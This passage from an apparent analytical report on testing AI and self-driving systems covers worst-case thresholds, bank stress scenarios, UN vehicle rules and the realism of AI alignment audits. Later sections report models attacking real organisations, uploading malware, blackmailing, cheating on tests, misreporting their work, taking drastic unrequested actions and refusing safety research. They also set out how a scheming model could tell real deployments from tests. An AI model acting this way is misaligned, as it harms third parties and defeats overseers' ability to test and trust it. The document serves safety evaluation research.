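If the two distributions are identical, it is 50%. It falls towards zero as they move apart or as the number of records grows.

The tester starts with a radius around the expected distribution, p, and finds the worst distribution within it. They then simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one, half from p and half from the worst distribution, and count how often the analyst misidentifies which distribution a dataset came from. If the error rate is above a chosen threshold, often 10% or 20%, they enlarge the radius and repeat. The result is the largest radius at which the worst distribution is still hard to rule out using a dataset of that size.

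In 4,000 records, the analyst expects four hard situations under p and about eight if the hard share is 0.21%. The analyst picks the higher share after seeing six or more. When p is true, the analyst wrongly picks the higher share 21% of the time, and when the higher share is true, they wrongly stay with p 15% of the time. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, about 18%, so a tester with a 10% threshold must allow for the higher share. With 100,000 records, the expected counts are 100 and 211. The analyst would confuse the two shares less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the tester can exclude the higher one.

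The threshold is easier to discuss than a Kullback–Leibler radius because it refers to a mistake a competent analyst could make. It also limits the implausible distributions that Wasserstein balls can contain. Papagoudis and Boskos criticize those balls because they may include distributions highly unlikely to have produced the observed data, which is close to Hansen and Sargent's objection.

The rule can still be very pessimistic about situations missing from the records. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that has never come up. With a threshold of 10%, the rule allows that situation to make up as much as 1.6/n of use, by the same kind of reasoning as for the zero-failure bound. With 100,000 records, this is 16 per million, nearly eight times B's entire failure rate in expected use. The tester can lower this figure only by collecting more records or finding another reason to believe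 no such situation exists.

Hansen and Sargent's rule, like statistical coverage, protects only against a model that was wrong all along, not against later changes. Using the rule also requires calculating the probability of the records under each alternative, which is simple for counts of hard situations but difficult for whole conversations or hours of video.

### A plausibility threshold from bank stress tests

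Banks face a similar choice when they test whether their loans and investments would survive a crisis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, requires banks' stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways of reducing risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) turns these requirements into a procedure.

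The analyst first describes a scenario by a list r of *risk factors*, such as interest rates, exchange rates and economic growth. From historical data they estimate the average μ of each factor and the covariance matrix Cov, which records how much the factors vary and how they move together. They then measure how unusual a scenario is by its *Mahalanobis distance*:

Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ)].

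With one factor, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also accounts for their correlations. If two interest rates have a correlation of 0.8, a scenario in which both rise by two standard deviations has a distance of 2.1. If one rises by two standard deviations and the other falls by two, the distance is 6.3, because the two rates seldom move in opposite directions.

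The analyst next chooses a threshold k and admits every scenario within distance k of the average. These scenarios fill an ellipsoid, which a computer searches for the scenario with the lowest expected profit. A higher k gives a more severe and less plausible worst case. The search can also find harmful combinations that have never occurred, which replaying past crises would miss.

Analysts often want to specify only a few factors. Breuer and colleagues prove that the most plausible way to fill in the others is to set each to its expected value given the specified ones. If the first interest rate rises by two standard deviations, the second is expected to rise by 1.6, and the scenario has a distance of 2. Leaving the second at its average would raise the distance to 3.3.

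Finally, the analyst checks how much of the worst-case loss each factor would cause if it changed alone. If these separate losses add up to much less than the total, the loss comes mainly from the factors changing together.

### Why one analyst's worst loss was 1.4 times another's

Earlier researchers had defined the ellipsoid by probability instead of distance, using the smallest one that contained, say, 95% of the probability. Breuer and colleagues reject this because the worst loss then depends on how many factors the analyst happens to use.

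In their example, two analysts study the same portfolio of bonds in ten foreign currencies. Both use yield curves, which show how interest rates depend on the length of a loan. The first analyst describes each curve at seven points and has 150 risk factors, while the second uses fifteen points and has 310. Both use an ellipsoid with a probability of 95%, but the second analyst finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large.

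Small deviations add up across factors. With n independent factors, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of n squared standardized deviations, each averaging 1. A typical scenario therefore lies at a distance of about √n, even when no single factor is unusual. To contain 95% of normally distributed scenarios, the ellipsoid must reach a distance of 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, which is 1.4 times as far.

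The search for the worst case can then put all of that distance on one damaging factor. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of ordinary outcomes therefore includes a hardly plausible scenario in which one factor moves by 13.4 standard deviations and all the others stay at their averages.

Breuer and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing k directly. Adding factors that don't affect the portfolio then leaves the worst loss unchanged. But k no longer corresponds to a probability that the ellipsoid will contain the real outcome. With 310 factors and a threshold of 4, nearly every real outcome lies outside the ellipsoid because many small deviations add up, most of which don't matter. The analyst therefore has to defend k as a judgement about how far the important factors could move.

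### What carries over to learned systems

The warning about fixed probability applies here too. If two testers describe the same traffic in different detail, a rule that fixes the confidence can give them different worst cases for the same car. The same effect reversed the ranking of A and B when the tester split the ordinary situations into 100 kinds.

A tester can also treat the mixture of situations as a risk factor. Suppose the hard share has averaged 0.1% over many months, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The ranking reverses when the hard share is about 5.5 standard deviations above its average, so a threshold of 3 favours A and a threshold of 6 favours B. The method doesn't determine which threshold is right, but it lets developers and critics debate whether to guard against a rise of more than five times the hard share's usual variation.

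Applying the threshold to single situations would give a cruder answer. B would look safer if hard situations passed the threshold, and otherwise A would. A failure search that weighs likelihood against danger is similarly sensitive to the weight it uses.

In driving tests, the advice on unspecified factors means that a tester who specifies heavy rain should also use the speeds and gaps that are usual in heavy rain. Fast, dense traffic in a downpour may be much less plausible than either condition alone. The check on single factors can show when conditions need to be tested together. If rain alone and a close cut-in alone each account for a tenth of the worst-case increase in crash risk, most of the increase comes from the combination, and separate tests would miss it.

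Other parts of the method do not transfer well. Breuer and colleagues assume *elliptical* distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and in which equal moves in opposite directions are equally likely. But the gap between two cars can't be negative, and its distribution is often far from symmetrical. Conversations have no obvious list of numerical factors. A bank's losses also tend to grow smoothly as conditions worsen, while a learned system may fail in a small set of ordinary situations that the search misses. Finally, an attacker may deliberately try to make a chatbot fail, whereas market movements aren't aimed at ruining one particular bank.

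### Legal limits on automated driving

Laws have usually set the limit with a phrase rather than a number. Under the UN's 2020 proposal for a regulation on automated lane keeping, the system should not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) warn that people may interpret this phrase differently. A related presentation, *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), treats it as two questions.

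"Reasonably foreseeable" excludes situations that are too implausible, and "preventable" excludes those so severe that no driver could avoid a crash, which would otherwise cause false alarms. The lane-keeping rules made "preventable" concrete for three kinds of motorway event by including models of a driver who brakes fully on noticing danger, but "reasonably foreseeable" has no such model. The automated system must avoid any collision that the modelled driver would have avoided.

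In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two much broader regulations on automated driving. One is Regulation No. 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation meant to also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), the countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

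The new rules use the old phrases differently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry body, quotes the early 2026 draft as requiring that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", and objects that this requirement is absolute and ignores hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. "Reasonably foreseeable" appears in the requirements for the *safety case*, the structured argument the manufacturer must make to show that the system is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the last amendments before adoption, which mostly concern numbering, fallback manoeuvres and data recording.

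Preventability comes up again in the discussion of what it means to cause a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal noting that some collisions are unavoidable, as when someone suddenly appears in the road, and so don't show that a system broke the rules. Another proposal, from the engineering body SAE, would have manufacturers analyse the cause of any collision during testing and show how they had fixed the system's part in it.

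The regulation's general standard is safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation published just before the vote. UN News (2026) describes the adopted rule in similar terms. The British government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In its work on lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

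None of these definitions specifies which distribution to use when comparing the car with the human. Suppose a competent driver fails once in a million ordinary situations and once in 2,000 hard ones. If one situation in 1,000 is hard, the driver fails about 1.5 times per million situations in expected use. System A fails 1.1 times per million, so it is safer than the driver overall, but it fails twice as often in hard situations. System B fails a fifth as often as the driver in hard situations but is less safe overall, with 2.1 failures per million. The manufacturer of either system could claim to meet the standard by choosing the comparison that favors its system.

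The draft guidance would allow this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed passage describes the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. Some proposed examples compare the system with a reference driver, and others assess its behaviour. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

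The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft gives no method for quantifying foreseeability or deciding how many scenarios are enough, which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". The complaint is fair, but the group proposes relying in the interim on the absence of "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure.

### Who should choose the limit

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer mostly decides how far from expected conditions to test. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a report of a March 2026 session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). For tests of how a vehicle responds when it can no longer drive normally, a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) encourages manufacturers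 to justify the scenarios they chose and the number.

It makes sense for the manufacturer to choose the limit, because it knows the system best and has most of the data on expected use. But it also gains from a narrow limit. The maker of System A would benefit from arguing that the hard share could never reach 0.21%, and the maker of System B from arguing that it could.

Authorities can make part of the choice themselves. The draft guidance would let an assessor run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the vehicle is designed for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) goes further and sets parameters for the traffic scenarios used in tests. With fixed parameters, all manufacturers face the same scenarios, but they can prepare for them. A scenario that is severe for one system may also be easy for another.

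*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), by Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt and colleagues, proposes letting the defence test programs that produce evidence for American criminal trials, such as those that estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The defence would choose a set of test distributions relevant to the case and look for those on which the program does worst. Defence lawyers often can't examine these programs properly, and a low average error rate is little help to a defendant whose case involves an unusual sample.

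The defence has a strong incentive to find the conditions that the developer overlooked or preferred to avoid. Its choice of conditions is also easier to limit than a general search for failures, because the facts of the case determine which conditions are relevant. The proposal still depends on access to the software and on money and expertise, which many defence lawyers lack.

Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one, so it makes sense to let the defence make the test more severe. In product approval, wrongly failing a self-driving car can also lead to deaths if it keeps a safer vehicle off the road. The British government makes a similar argument, warning that a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver would probably delay deployment and the safety benefits it expects. Also, unlike in a trial, no single opponent represents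 everyone a car or chatbot might harm.

A more workable version for these products would split the choice in two. An authority would fix the size of the set before anyone saw the results, using the record of past changes if one exists. Independent critics would then look for the worst distribution in the set. The makers of A and B could still argue about whether 0.21% was within reach, but only before they knew which answer favoured them.

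## Keeping severe tests realistic

After agreeing on a limit to severity, testers still have to reproduce harsh conditions faithfully, which gets harder as the conditions become more extreme. Engineers have little real data from extreme situations to check a simulator against. A scenario designed to tempt a language model into misbehaving may look so unlike ordinary use that the model recognises it as a test.

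### Checking simulated traffic against records

A driving simulator has to reproduce both how other road users behave and how the tested car responds. To check the other road users' behavior, engineers can start the simulator from the opening seconds of many recorded drives, let the simulated vehicles continue on their own, and compare the distributions of measures such as speed, gap and *time to collision* with those in the recordings. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Individual simulated drives don't have to match their recordings, because the real drivers could have acted differently.

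This works well for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour. Feng and colleagues had about 14,000 recorded lane changes for their motorway simulation. A type of cut-in that makes up 1 in 1,000 lane changes would appear about 14 times in that data, so its estimated frequency could easily be off by 50%. A type that never appeared could still make up as many as 1 in 4,700, by the zero-failure bound.

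Engineers can check the simulated car's responses by repeating a manoeuvre in the simulator and on a test track, but gentle manoeuvres are a poor check of how it responds in emergencies. Suppose the simulated car can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared on a wet road and the real one at only 6. They behave identically when both brake gently at 2. In an emergency stop from 30 metres per second, the simulated car needs 64 metres and the real one 75. If the simulated car stops with 5 metres to spare, the real one would crash.

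A failure search can also find crashes that no car could have avoided. To identify these, engineers can calculate the braking needed to prevent a collision:

required braking = v²/(2d),

where v is the closing speed and d is the gap, assuming that the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. The answer depends on when they calculate it. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 12 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower than the tested car. The car can avoid a crash by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, which is well within its limits. If it does nothing for 0.7 seconds, the gap shrinks to 5 metres and the required braking rises to 10, more than most cars can manage. An engineer who looked only at that moment would call the crash unavoidable and excuse an autopilot that had reacted too late.

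The truck study by Warner and colleagues has this weakness. They excused the planner for four collisions in which the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only just before impact. The UN's lane-keeping rules handle timing better, because the driver they model starts braking when he or she notices the danger.

### Comparing test transcripts with real ones

In tests of language models, the simulator is often another language model. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, gives an auditor model a short description of a scenario. The auditor then writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls. This invented material can reveal that the scenario is a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how a judge model recognised such audits.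 Common clues were transcripts that seemed too clean, simulated users who behaved unnaturally and artificial pressure on the tested model.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested is a poor measure of realism. Asking a model to rate a single transcript is also unreliable. When Kissane and colleagues tried this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. They prefer the realism win rate, which uses a judge to compare each test transcript with real ones. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

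Kissane and colleagues applied this measure to five coding scenarios. In each one, Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a program to pass automated checks that the user had told it not to change. No repair could satisfy all the checks, so the model might cheat by rewriting one. In ordinary audits, the auditor invented the program, tools and standing instructions, and the average win rate was 4.6%. When the researchers gave the auditor a library of real ones, the win rate rose to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly.

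Sonnet 4.5 may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, in which case the less realistic audits were already informative. Or 32.8% may be too low to make a difference. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is in a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the margin of error was large.

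The win rate also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues used 25 coding sessions from one researcher's work and a mixed set of 30 transcripts that included harmful requests and conversations with vulnerable users. If all the real transcripts show routine work, a judge can do well by picking the more dramatic transcript as the test.

Their approach did not help with ordinary chat, where imitating how users write matters most. Giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did not make its messages much more convincing.

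### Using the tested model as an editor

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two other techniques. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and explains how to make it more realistic, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds of criticism and revision, a copy of the tested model compares the four results in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the winner.

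The other technique, *DISH*, runs the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the model receives the same standing instructions, tool definitions and reminders as in actual use. The table shows the realism win rates, as judged by a copy of the tested model.

| Tested model | 149 varied scenarios: ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: ordinary audit | With DISH |
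|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

All the rates rose but stayed far below 50%. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both techniques in the coding scenarios worked better than using either alone, but raised GPT-5.5's rate to only 9%.

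The gains from critique refinement may be partly an artefact, because copies of the same model both chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. However, the tested models also mentioned being in a test less often, and two other models made that assessment.

More capable models seem to find tests easier to recognise. In a related experiment with ordinary audits, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, picked the test as real 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts also differed. Even so, developers can't assume that a test realistic enough for one model will be realistic enough for its successor.

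Critique refinement also made audits drift from the behaviour they were meant to test. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well they kept to the intended scenario. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The method also gives the tested model some influence over its own audit, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model was trying to exploit this.

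A tester could instead use the extra computing power for longer audits with more attempts to provoke misbehaviour. When Ahlqvist and colleagues did this and kept the worst attempt from each audit, they found more misbehaviour than with critique refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. They prefer this method for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game tests, but would prioritise realism for a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test.

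### When the task gives the test away

A model can recognise a test from its simulated surroundings, such as an unconvincing tool result, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied these two kinds of clue separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Working at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, they built an imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri. They used it to simulate everyday tasks from the institute's own coding work and scenarios in which the model helped with safety research at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage that research.

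On the everyday tasks, three Anthropic models could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were higher than in everyday work. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

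The success with everyday tasks may not extend to newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding tasks, and neither critique refinement nor DISH alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different simulators, which could explain some of the difference.

Kissane and colleagues had the same problem with a scenario that tempted a model to prevent its own shutdown. The win rate was close to zero even when the auditor had real resources. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real resources then raised it only to 19.3%.

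A real situation can also look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A low win rate can therefore mean the situation is unusual, even if the simulation is good.

Souly and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour in tests it can recognise may still represent its behaviour in real use, if high-stakes tasks there make it equally suspicious that it is being tested. This would require the simulated surroundings to contain no extra clues and the real tasks to resemble the tested ones.

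Newer models seem to suspect tests very often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Deployment simulation, which starts from real conversations, raises far less suspicion, but it can't test situations that users have not yet brought to a model.

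A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often the suspicion affects behavior, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse than it would in real use, or by how much, so readers don't know in which direction to adjust the audit results.

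### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The best-known contrived scenarios are Anthropic's blackmail tests from 2025. A model acting as an email agent at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

Critics say that such tests show little about ordinary use. The scenario combines a threat, a convenient secret and almost no acceptable way out, and a model may simply be continuing the story that these elements suggest. Ahlqvist and colleagues partly support this view. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's misconduct consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach anyone else. This combination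 never arose in the more realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, who reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to almost zero by making the environment more realistic and nudging the agents less.

However, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash misbehaved more in the realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported doing things it had not done. Contrived tests can therefore miss real problems as well as raise false alarms.

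Defenders of contrived scenarios argue that testers can't wait for rare situations to happen, so they must build them. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had people with AI expertise rate 100 of their 904 test scenarios from 1 to 5. Plausibility averaged 3.86, the lowest of the five ratings, while the importance of AI handling the situation well averaged 4.23. They attribute the lower plausibility to deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which they consider essential to include. But a model may still classify a scenario as a test even when people find it plausible.

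The dispute is partly about two different quantities. A contrived test can estimate F(x), the chance of failure in a situation x, only if the model behaves as it would in a real case. It doesn't measure p(x), how often the situation occurs. If a model blackmails someone 80% of the time in a situation that makes up one in a billion uses, that situation adds 0.8 per billion to the overall failure probability. A 1% failure rate in a situation that makes up one in 1,000 uses adds 10,000 per billion.

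The critics' argument is strongest when a failure depends on several pressures at once, as GPT-5.5's did. Testers can check for this by removing the pressures one at a time. A failure that disappears when any one is removed is probably much rarer in use than one that persists through most of the removals.

Behaviour seen in contrived tests sometimes appears in real work. In their sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. The model later refused an ordinary request from one of the researchers to help format descriptions of those scenarios. They describe this as anecdotal evidence.

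### Why a dangerous deployment can give itself away

Developers who don't yet trust a model must test it where it can't do serious harm, but a useful deployment gives it real power. Better simulation may never remove this difference. A model with harmful goals could therefore behave well by default and wait for an opportunity too dangerous to be a test. It would need to recognise only a few such opportunities, not classify every situation correctly.

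The need to keep tests safe also makes it hard to measure how well a model can tell tests from real use. Testers can build a mock deployment and see whether the model distinguishes it from an ordinary test. But the mock deployment has to be safe too, so the model could correctly treat both as tests and still recognise a real deployment later.

The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes how a model might recognise a real opportunity by estimating how much the situation would cost to fake and whether a tester would spend that much. If someone types that they control a nuclear arsenal and asks whether to threaten the world with it, the message could be a test that took a minute to write. Faking free access to the internet and to a company's internal records would be enormously expensive, because thousands of details would have to agree and the model would need to find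 only one mistake to recognise the test.

The essay assumes a capable model that plans ahead and has aims that conflict with people's interests. It doesn't claim that such models are likely, but it argues that they would eventually meet opportunities too expensive to fake, because companies build powerful models for important work. If so, good behaviour in earlier tests would be no evidence that such a model was safe. The tests could still catch models that don't plan ahead like this.

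The essay discusses several partial answers:

- Developers can restrict what the model learns about its situation. They must do this in use as well as in tests, because if a model has internet access only in use, that access reveals that it is not in a test. But the most important tasks often require the most information.
- They can add deliberate mistakes to real deployments, so that mistakes no longer indicate a test. The essay rejects this, because developers can't safely corrupt information that the task requires and can imitate only the mistakes they have thought of.
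- They can ask the model not to investigate whether it is in a test and to report if it becomes sure. Breaking these instructions would be a warning sign. However, some tasks would reveal the answer even to a cooperative model, and a company under commercial pressure might ignore the warnings.
- They can examine the model's internal activity for reasoning about tests. If their tools could do this reliably, they could also use them to look for harmful aims directly.
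- They can test the model on their own real work. An AI company can do this relatively cheaply for sabotage of AI research, because the documents and data are genuine.

According to the essay, testing on real work is the most promising approach, but the tester still has to prevent real consequences without letting the model find out. For example, a researcher might submit the proper version of a real grant proposal, then test whether a model would sabotage the proposal. The model could notice that the deadline had passed or find the confirmation email.

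Even tests that perfectly imitated real use would not catch every failure. A model could misbehave at random, with a small probability at each apparent opportunity. The chance that its first misbehaviour would occur in a test is 90% if there are nine indistinguishable tests for every real use, but only 10% if there are nine real uses for every test.

### Real targets in supposedly simulated tests

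Some recent models have made the opposite mistake, treating the real world as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden data. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

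Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen login details to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

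Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, although that date was correct. The research model spent a long time checking its surroundings and at first concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. Such a copy would have been absurdly expensive, by the reasoning in the essay on the cost of tests. These models were therefore either bad at this kind of reasoning or inclined to accept whatever let them continue.

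Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September 2026, after more analysis and the discovery of a fourth incident, it withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed. It concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

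Added realism had less effect on Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as a real company. It acted against the target in about 69% of reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the user reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had treated the attack as permitted, so making the test more realistic without stating the limits did not help.

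Anthropic later recreated similar situations in a sealed simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. Since it really was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real use. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

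*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In the paper's simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is only being tested is therefore a weak excuse for such behaviour.

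The incidents also support the defenders of contrived scenarios, which might seem too artificial to be worth testing. Before release, Anthropic had never run a security exercise with no permitted solution and contradictory signs about whether it was real, and its audits did not reveal how serious the misbehaviour could be. It has since added this kind of exercise to its standard tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues were investigating a separate incident at UK AISI, where testers had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*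 (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm, but that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. This makes the tests safer but less realistic for agents that will work online. A simulated internet can restore some realism, but a capable model may recognise it as fake. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

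## What each kind of test allows one to conclude

Any conclusion a tester draws from a test about how the system will behave in use depends on assumptions that the test can't check. The table lists these assumptions for five kinds of result.

| Result | What the tester can conclude | Assumptions | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in n runs under expected conditions | The failure probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | The runs are independent, and future use will resemble the records | False assurance if hard situations become more common. False alarm if n is so large that even a good system would probably fail once |
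| A reweighted estimate from harder conditions | The failure probability is close to the estimate | The tests reach every important kind of failure, and the weights are right | False assurance if the tests miss a kind of failure. False alarm if one failure with a huge weight dominates |
| A failure found by search | The system can fail in this way | The situation could really occur, and a good system could have coped with it | False alarm if no system could have coped. False assurance if developers fix this failure and assume there are no others |
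| A search that found no failure | The system is less likely to be unsafe than it seemed before | The search would probably have found a failure in an unsafe system | False assurance if the search was weak or looked in the wrong place |
| A worst-case bound over a set of distributions | The failure rate will stay below the bound for every distribution in the set | Actual use will stay inside the set, and the measured failure rates are accurate | False assurance if use moves outside the set. False alarm if the worst distribution could never occur |

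### Passing a test

A clean result is more reassuring the more likely an unsafe system was to fail the test. Kaur measures this by comparing two possibilities, such as that a model is unsafe and gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, or that it is acceptable and does so for 0.5%. An acceptable model is about 14 times as likely as an unsafe one to get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3.

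The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a red team finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none in a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the red team instead finds failures in 85% of acceptable models, finding none lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A search that finds failures in most unsafe models is therefore informative only if it finds them much less often in acceptable ones.

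Developers can estimate the first of these rates by running the search on a model that they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the fault. The second rate is harder to estimate. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires a different expert or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

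The same worst-case bound can cause a false alarm about one system and false assurance about another. Suppose the developer requires fewer than 5 failures per million uses and allows for a hard share of up to 1%. System A fails with a worst case of 10.1 failures per million, and System B passes with 3.0. Rejecting A is a false alarm if the hard share never exceeds about 0.49%, and passing B is false assurance if the share later rises above about 3%.

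### Failing a test

A failure found by search proves that the system can fail only if the system was to blame, so someone has to check. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes generated by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous traffic situations. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of them. In another study, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 crashes, so none of them was a failure of the autopilot.

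To avoid this, Li and colleagues recommend test cases in which other traffic obeys the rules and the tested car has at least one safe response within its physical limits. The case must also require the tested car to respond. For example, if two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed and their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, they may miss each other even if the tested car ignores the other.

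A single failure can be evidence that a model's failure rate is low. In Kaur's example with 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. Exactly one failure therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven. But one failure that others can reproduce is enough to show that a model is capable of producing something dangerous, regardless of how many clean results there are.

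### When a severe test can compare two systems

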